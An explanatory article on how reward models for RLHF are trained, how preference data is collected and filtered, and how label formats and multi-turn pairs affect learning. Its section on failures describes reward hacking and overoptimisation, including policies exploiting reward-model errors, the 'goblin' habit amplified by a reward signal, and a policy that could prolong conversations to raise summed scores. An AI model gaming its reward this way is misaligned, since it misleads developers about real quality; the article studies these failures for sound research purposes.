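# Preference data and overfitting in reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback

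## What a reward model is and how it is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. People cannot judge every answer the model produces during training, so the developer first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

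### The three stages

Researchers first used human feedback in this way on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI set the pattern for general-purpose language models in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still presents the basic method this way.

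In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt, the response the contractor preferred (the chosen response) and the other response (the rejected response). The team trained the reward model on these pairs. The third stage needed no human labels. The policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

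Reinforcement learning from human feedback worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### From comparisons to a loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer from their supervised model and trained the network to output a single number instead. In the common design Lambert describes, the network reads the prompt and response together, and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the final token into one score for the whole response. The reward model can be a different size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of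 6 billion parameters throughout, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

The labels are choices, and the network produces scores, so training needs a rule connecting the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that item A beats item B to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strengths are e^a and e^b, the scores a and b can be any numbers, positive or negative, and

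P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by e^a. It is the logistic function of a − b, often written σ(a − b). So the difference between the two scores is the log odds that a labeller will prefer A.

Training looks for the network weights under which the labels in the dataset are most probable. Multiplying thousands of probabilities together is awkward, so one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flips the sign to get a quantity to minimise. For each pair this gives the Bradley–Terry loss:

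loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response).

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also cautions that representing human values as a single number is an approximation, not a claim about what they really are. Some patterns of choice do not fit this approximation. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

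Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first response. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller instead prefers the second response, to which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

The two losses differ by exactly 1.0, which is the gap between the scores. The difference equals the score gap for any pair, so reversing a label adds more to the loss when the model is more confident. With a gap of 5, the loss is 0.007 if the label agrees with the model and 5.007 if it does not. The reversed label also produces a larger gradient. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that the label contradicts. This is 0.27 for the original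 label and 0.73 for the reversed one, so a single mislabelled pair can outweigh two correct ones.

Labellers often disagree without either label being a mistake. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first response, the average loss over their labels is lowest when the reward model scores that response 1.0 higher than the second. The loss is then 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts even odds. But when a dataset has only one label for a pair, widening the gap in favour of the preferred response always lowers the loss, so there is no way to tell from that pair how large the gap should be.

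The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 0.73. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better, and a score by itself does not show that a response is good. The loss does not set a zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues chose one before reinforcement learning by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

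### Measuring the reward model and the policy

The simplest check on a trained reward model is its held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in training that it ranks the same way the labeller did. Random guessing would score 50%, and even a good model scores well below 100% because people disagree about which response is better. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When the InstructGPT team trained reward models on data from four groups of labellers and tested them on data from a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, three percentage points below that agreement rate.

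Researchers usually measure how far training has moved the policy with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To estimate it, they sample many responses from the current policy, divide each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the policy has not changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence is 1 nat if every response the policy now gives has become e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was at the start. In InstructGPT's third stage, the reward was the reward model's score minus a multiple of the response's log ratio, which penalized the policy for moving away from the supervised model.

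A reward model can also steer output without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them to select the best. The selected responses follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the policy's original distribution is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, so each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

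Neither accuracy nor KL divergence measures whether the answers are getting better. Measuring that requires fresh human judgements at many points in training, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest, they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and later fell. This is an example of overoptimisation, which means training or selecting so hard for the reward model's score that true quality levels off or falls.

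The design is still in use, but it measures only the gap between a proxy and its labels, not any gap between the labels and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit, raises the further concern that a proxy of the same type as the gold model may share its biases, and so appear better than human readers would judge it to be.

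### Three different failures

Three separate problems can lead a policy to score well on the reward model while people dislike its answers. They call for different remedies, so it is imprecise to call them all "overfitting".

A reward model overfits to the comparisons during training when it fits details of the training pairs that do not hold for new pairs of the same kind, such as one labeller's quirks or the wording of a prompt that appears many times. Its loss then keeps falling on the training pairs while it rises on held-out ones. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfit within a single pass over the data until they grouped the comparisons by prompt. This overfitting can happen without a policy, and a held-out set from the same source is enough to detect it.

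A reward model can score well on held-out comparisons and still make errors on responses unlike those compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer is always better among the labelled responses, the reward model may learn to reward length well past the point where it helps. Held-out accuracy will not reveal this error, because the held-out pairs cover the same range of lengths as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning is likely to produce responses unlike those compared, because it changes the policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from supervised policies, but the reward model was used to score a policy that was moving away from them.

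Any reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. These errors roughly cancel over randomly chosen responses, but a policy trained to raise the score exploits them by drifting towards overrated responses. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. On average, the real gain in quality from selecting a high-scoring response is the apparent gain multiplied by the variance of quality and divided by the variance of the score. If quality and noise have equal variance, half the apparent gain is real. The shortfall occurs even when the reward model has not overfitted and every response resembles its training data.

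In that simple case, true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so noise of this kind cannot explain the fall in gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to errors on unfamiliar responses. Training moves the policy toward responses that the reward model misjudges, and the further the policy moves, the larger the reward model's errors tend to be. The policy does not need to intend this. The researchers say the policies in their 2022 experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

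The resulting behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the score without giving what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", though the habit also spread to answers given without the personality. A single use of the word does an answer little harm, and a person comparing two responses might well have liked it, but training turned a slight preference in the scores into a habit.

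### Where reward models are still used, and why labels are scarce

Developers can avoid much of this by not using a learned score. If a program can check the answer to a task, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, the program can supply the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, since a learned scorer is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. General helpfulness mostly cannot be made checkable, so developers still train reward models for it.

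Recent systems combine checking programs with reward models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super that sends each response to one or the other, depending on the task. NVIDIA also trained a separate chat specialist, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and the final model learned from it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model for tasks that have no such check. Both systems use a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses by writing text, whereas the classic design outputs only a number. The one for Step 3.5 Flash was still trained on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one above. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) keeps the classic design, using a Bradley–Terry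 model to score search tasks, alongside exact matching for mathematics and test cases for code.

All of these reward models depend on comparisons, which are slow to make because a person has to read two answers carefully. As a result, no person has judged almost any of the responses that a reward model scores. HelpSteer3, a public dataset that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists among the sources for its RLHF stage, contains 40,500 labelled preference examples according to *RRC* (2026). Nemotron 3.5 Super's reinforcement learning ran in batches of 8,192, so within five updates the policy had written more responses than HelpSteer3 has labelled examples.

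## Collecting prompts, responses and preference labels

To build a preference dataset, a developer gathers and cleans prompts, generates two or more responses to each, collects judgements of the responses, discards judgements that look unreliable, and sets some pairs aside for testing. Two teams carried out these steps quite differently in 2022, and most later datasets use parts of one team's approach or the other's.

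### InstructGPT: screened labellers and detailed instructions

OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from its Playground, a web page where customers could try its models. OpenAI repeatedly notified customers that it might train on what they typed. Contractors wrote the first prompts because people rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with worked examples, and some followed uses that customers had described when applying for access. Contractors wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and customers wrote the other 26,584.

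Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts by checking for long shared openings, and took at most 200 prompts from each user. They dropped training prompts that contained personal information. They also split the data by user, so that no one in the training set also appeared in the validation or test sets. The same person often sends slight variations of one prompt, so a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and held-out data and inflated held-out accuracy.

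The remaining prompts were mostly short, and half of those used to train the reward model had 64 tokens or fewer. More than 96% of the data was in English. Requests to write something made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, and open questions made up another 12.4%.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labelling through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on flagging and ranking, so it selected partly for labellers who shared the researchers' judgement.

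For each prompt, a contractor rated every response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction), and then ranked the responses. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the reward model's training data, but OpenAI told them to do the opposite when evaluating the finished policy.

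The screening may not have made the labellers more consistent. Labellers in a second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers.

### Anthropic: good writers and few rules

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser procedure. Workers from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote their own prompts in open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

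Anthropic selected Mechanical Turk workers by their writing, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. About 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers read their conversations and kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. The researchers measured agreement only afterwards, and found that they and the workers chose the same response about 63% of the time, which they called poor. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' choices did. This is possible because a model fitted to many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes. It cannot average out mistakes that the workers shared, and the workers did little fact-checking. They often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

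Anthropic collected two datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Conversations with the first model yielded 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16, added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and a series of policies trained with reinforcement learning added 22,000 for helpfulness. Most experiments combined the first two batches and held out 5% for testing. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

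### Datasets in current use

The leading companies disclose little about how they collect preferences today. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. He says a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. A small contract costs around $500,000, and buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

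NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best-documented recent collections of human preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) takes its prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of real chatbot conversations, sampled to cover a range of topics, languages and difficulty levels. Seventeen language models wrote the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. Where a prompt included earlier turns, these models also rewrote the assistant's side so that no text from ChatGPT remained. Automated and manual checks removed unsafe material.

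Three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions, then judged each pair. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and code went to people who had worked as software engineers. Annotators could search the internet but not consult a language model. Each chose a nonzero whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified the choice in a sentence or two.

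The team dropped a pair if any annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgements closest to one another. It dropped the pair if these three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest integer. Some of the 40,476 pairs in the release average to zero, and the team left these out when training reward models.

After filtering, agreement is very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But keeping the three closest judgements guarantees a high figure. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) reports kappa before and after filtering for an earlier dataset that went through the same procedure. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw judgements, 0.843 after the team removed outliers and widely split pairs, and 0.878 after it also removed the 22% of pairs that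 averaged to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, of which 352 were for validation.

The vendor also affects the labels. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave judgements near −2 or 2, while judgements from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge firmly, or that Translated's prompts, which were not in English, were easier and produced responses closer in quality. Either way, a label such as "much better" may not mean the same thing throughout a dataset.

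The Chinese company Skywork AI built its collections by pooling other people's data. Its 2024 dataset had 80,000 preference pairs. For the next one, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the team worked in two stages, gathering 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran in eight rounds. People checked a small set of pairs, following written guidelines for each one and using search engines and language models. Language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. When it ranked a pair wrongly or with low confidence, they looked for similar pairs to label in the next round. They retrieved eight new pairs for each error and fewer for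 each correct ranking, in proportion to the model's uncertainty.

The second stage was automated. The team kept pairs whose existing labels matched the reward model's ranking and used language models to judge the rest. They also checked labels against another reward model trained only on human-checked data. About 14 million pairs failed. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and added those that then passed, their best model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were backwards, although the team did not inspect the swapped pairs to confirm it.

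Some preference pairs need no judge because the way they are made determines which response is preferred. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, including about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3 after ties were removed. The team constructed the rest by having a language model rewrite each prompt so that it was slightly off topic. A stronger model answered the rewritten prompt, and a weaker model answered the original. The weaker model's answer became the chosen response because it addressed the original prompt. A reward model cannot rank such a pair correctly just by recognising which answer came from the more capable model. The team also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, without success.

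### What each kind of label records

Labellers can express a preference in several ways, and each loses something.

| Format | What the labeller does | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Picks the better of two responses | Which response is better | How much better, and why |
| Ranking | Orders several responses | A consistent order across many pairs | The distance between neighbours |
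| Graded preference | Picks a response and says how much better it is | Direction and preference margin | Reasons, and whether either response is good |
| Ratings by aspect | Scores each response separately, for example on correctness | Absolute quality and some of the reasons | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |

It was long unclear whether ratings or preferences make better reward models, because no public dataset had both for the same responses. HelpSteer2 has both. Annotators rated each response in a pair on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two responses. The two formats mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But helpfulness ratings missed some differences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

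Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs. A model that predicted the helpfulness rating scored 93.0, while one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the preference margin, scored 91.5.

Two losses use the margin m, the labeller's rating of how much better the preferred response is (1, 2 or 3). The margin loss subtracts m from the score gap, giving −log σ(gap − m). The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, giving −m log σ(gap). Suppose a labeller judged one response much better than the other (m = 3) and the reward model scores it 1.0 higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss pushes for a gap wider than 3, which assumes that the labeller's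 scale and the model's scores share a unit. The scaled loss only weights the pair as if it appeared three times in the dataset.

The margin loss did no better than the ordinary one, at 91.5, but the scaled loss reached 92.7. This was within 0.3 points of the ratings model, a gap too small to separate the two on a benchmark of this size. Combining both kinds of label worked better. Training on ratings first and then on preferences with the scaled loss gave 93.7, and extrapolating further in the direction of the second round of training gave 94.1. The choice of format therefore seems to matter less than using all the information in the labels, though this comes from one small dataset and one benchmark.

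*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of a preference margin: the strength the annotator stated ("slight" or "clear"), the time the annotator took, and the agreement among four annotators. Its method assumes only that the measure puts comparisons in roughly the right order. It sorts a small group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order in its score gaps. For stated strength and response time, each group came from a single annotator, since a fast annotator may spend less time on a hard choice than a slow annotator spends on an easy one. With only one comparison in a group, the loss reduces to Bradley–Terry.

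On MultiPref, a dataset labeled by 227 crowdworkers, using agreement between annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. It also matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using stated preference strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using response time did not help. Measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so a team that would otherwise buy one label per pair saves less than the 30% figure suggests.

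These results fit with those from HelpSteer2 better than they appear to. Stated preference strength helped there, but each HelpSteer2 margin was an average over three annotators. A pair got a 3 only if nearly all of them felt strongly, so the margin also partly measured agreement.

### Disagreement and the limit on accuracy

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other. A perfect model would side with the majority on every pair, so its accuracy against one randomly chosen labeller would equal the average share of labellers in the majority.

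If the same share q of labellers is in the majority on every pair, two random labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% then gives q = 0.836, so the perfect model would score 83.6%. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 45.2% of pairs must be unanimous to produce the same agreement rate. The perfect model would get all of those right and half of the rest, for a score of 72.6%.

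Every other pattern of opinion falls between these two cases. InstructGPT's reward models scored 72.4% on labellers whose data they had trained on. That score may be close to the limit or more than ten points below it, and finding out would require many labels for each pair.

Some disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called a response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest preferences.

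Filtering out contested pairs raises held-out accuracy partly by making the test easier, so a score on a filtered test set is not comparable with one on raw labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) objects that majority labels and filtering discard the information about which judgements were contested. It also argues that many annotations express no real preference, particularly on complex, value-laden questions. If so, dropping a pair loses little when votes split because people's answers are unstable, but a great deal when two groups hold firm and opposite views. The split looks the same in both cases. Asking the same people twice would distinguish them, but this was not done routinely for any of the datasets described here.

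### Labels from AI

Language models can compare responses far more cheaply than people can, and they often prefer the same response that people do. *TaP* (2025), which presents a system for generating preference data automatically, measured agreement on 300 samples. Pairs of people agreed nearly 80% of the time. People and language models agreed about as often or more, up to 90.33% of the time, and different language models agreed more than 90% of the time.

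High agreement among models could mean that they judge well, in which case one is enough, or that they share a bias, which using more of them will not reveal. Wang and colleagues argue against relying on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which labelled two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. GPT-4 ranked only 86.0% of RewardBench's pairs correctly, and it favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms also restrict commercial use of the labels. The order of the responses can also affect language models' judgements. A 2023 study of GPT-4 and Claude as judges found position biases between 25% and 75%, whereas people in HelpSteer2 preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Shuffling the order, as Skywork did, keeps position bias from systematically favouring one response, but the labels remain noisy.

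A reward model can also score higher on a test because the test labels share a bias with its training labels. Wang and colleagues compared their best HelpSteer2 model with a Skywork model whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. In RewardBench's hardest chat category, the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts that GPT-4 had labelled, but the two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts that people had labelled.

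Liu and colleagues directly compared human and AI labelling by adding the same pool of unchecked pairs to a small starting dataset and filtering the pool in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone.

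The advantage depended largely on the help annotators had. In a second experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point differences the team had found between unfiltered batches of data. Annotators who also had machine-written notes on what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1 points. With search engines and language models to help them check facts and run code, they raised it by 3.2 points. The best labels therefore came from people working with AI, which HelpSteer3 ruled out by banning language models.

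These experiments used judges from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale. Today's models are considerably better at checking answers, so the 0.1-point result probably understates what AI labelling can now do. However, a more capable judge does not necessarily have different preferences, so shared bias may remain. According to Lambert, it is not known how the leading companies now divide the work between people and AI.

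### Quality against quantity

More labels of the same kind help, with diminishing returns. In Anthropic's 2022 data, Bai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the dataset raised accuracy by about the same amount.

The size of a preference dataset is a poor guide to how much it improves a model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter language model on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged its results over a broad set of tests. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model scored 56.8 before this training and 56.9 after training on half a million pairs based on Reddit votes. It scored 58.1 with Anthropic's 158,530 pairs and 58.0 with the 9,270 pairs in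 the first HelpSteer dataset.

The best result, 61.0, came from 60,908 pairs in UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 had rated each response on several aspects. Using GPT-4's single overall rating of the same responses gave 60.3. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, lowered the average to 51.5, mainly because safety scores fell sharply. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preference labels mattered more than the quality of the responses. But their 14 datasets differ in prompts, responses and labels all at once, so the comparison is better evidence of which datasets work than of why they work.

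Liu and colleagues separate the effects of size and quality more cleanly, because they filtered a single pool. With an early version of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs left the reward model no better than one trained on the small dataset they had started from. Its score kept rising as they added filtered pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of the filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the pool, already beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. That comparison assumes that the training data, which came from more than 40 public sources, did not overlap with the benchmarks.

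## Whole conversations, final replies and partial replies

Every preference label compares two pieces of text. In a conversation, setting up this comparison involves three separate choices that are easy to confuse: how much of the dialogue the reward model reads, where the two texts differ, and what the labeller judges. For example, a reward model may read ten turns of dialogue and still learn only from differences in the last one.

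Suppose a user asks an assistant for a dinner menu for six people, and the assistant suggests lasagne. The user says one guest cannot eat dairy, so the assistant suggests a vegetable curry. The user then asks for a shopping list, and the assistant writes one. A developer could turn this dialogue into a preference pair in at least four ways.

| Design | What the reward model reads | Where the two texts differ | What the labeller judges |
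|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn pair | The first request and the reply | The menu | Which menu is better |
| Final-turn pair | All three requests and replies | The shopping list | Which list is better, given the conversation so far |
| Whole-conversation pair | All three requests and replies | Anywhere after the first request, including the user's later messages | Which conversation went better |
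| Truncated pair | The conversation, with the list cut off halfway | The first half of the list | Which complete list is better |

A reward model trained on final-turn pairs can learn to give a lower score to a shopping list that includes cheese when a guest's diet excludes it. It can't learn this from single-turn pairs, because the guest's diet comes up later in the conversation. Neither kind of pair records that the assistant could have asked about diets before suggesting lasagne.

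### Clips of behaviour

The problem goes back to the robots and video games on which researchers first tried human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which showed better behaviour. Their reward model scored each time step separately. To predict a person's choice, the team added up the scores in each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula:

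P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(total score of clip 1 − total score of clip 2).

Each label therefore covered a whole clip, while each score covered a fraction of a second. A single label isn't enough to identify which moment decided the choice, because it pushes up the score of every step in the preferred clip equally. The network has to learn which moments matter from many clips that share some kinds of moment but not others.

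In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. They compared clips nearly as fast as still frames, and the clip comparisons were much more informative. On the robot tasks, getting the same results from single frames would have required significantly more comparisons. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way.

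Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. However, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of the game Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Adding up scores assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total score because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably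 prefer the driving in the second.

They propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total possible from the start − (score collected in the clip + best total possible from the end).

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Two clips start with the van four steps away. In the first it drives two steps closer, and in the second two steps further away. Both clips score −2, so comparing summed scores gives even odds. The regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 for the first clip and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 for the second. If people choose by regret, the first clip has a σ(4), or 98%, chance of being preferred.

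To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a small grid, including what each event was worth in dollars, and had them compare clips. Over 1,812 choices by 50 people, the average loss was 0.57 under regret and 0.62 under the summed score, against 0.69 for always predicting even odds. This is a modest improvement, equivalent to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% instead of 54%. The difference mattered more for the policies the van learned. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-score model, because without that batch the model's policies did worse than random moves.

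Regret is harder to use because calculating it requires knowing the best possible behaviour under the reward function that training is meant to find. Knox and colleagues therefore had to approximate it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the summed score is still appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it.

Summing also makes the zero point matter, and comparisons cannot determine it. Adding 2 to the score of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it turns the van's loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so the best policy is never to arrive. Chat training usually avoids this by scoring one reply at a time. If a developer instead added up a reward model's scores over a conversation, and the scores were mostly positive, the policy could raise its total by keeping the user talking.

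### The final-turn pair

Multi-turn chat datasets mostly consist of final-turn pairs, in which the two conversations are identical except for the last reply. Anthropic's 2022 data took this form because workers carried on each conversation from the reply they had just chosen. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the reward model's input for each reply was the whole conversation up to and including that reply.

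In Knox and colleagues' terms, each reply is a clip one step long. Their argument still applies, because a labeller can look ahead. A labeller who prefers a reply that asks about allergies to one that gives a lasagne recipe straight away is judging where the reply leads as well as what it contains. The reward model then learns the reply's advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best reply available, taking later turns into account. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers treat the advantage as an ordinary reward. The distinction may matter less in practice for language models than for robots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 result that the main method of fine-tuning language models follows whether preferences are assumed to reflect reward or advantage.

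Bai and colleagues tested whether their reward models were less accurate on longer dialogues. Accuracy was somewhat higher on the first exchange and nearly constant after that. This is weak evidence that the models could judge a whole conversation, because the test at every turn was to choose between two versions of one reply.

Final-turn pairs teach a reward model which reply suits a given history, but they cannot directly teach it which histories are good. The earlier turns are part of the shared prompt, so any points the model gives them cancel in the loss. If a reward model gives the dinner dialogue 1.5 points for the switch to curry, plus 1.0 for a good shopping list or 0.2 for a poor one, the scores are 2.5 and 1.7. The gap of 0.8 would be the same if the model gave the switch −3 points. The model's scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing two complete conversations. Scoring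 each reply at its own turn and adding up the results does not solve this, because each score includes an unknown constant that can differ from one prefix to the next.

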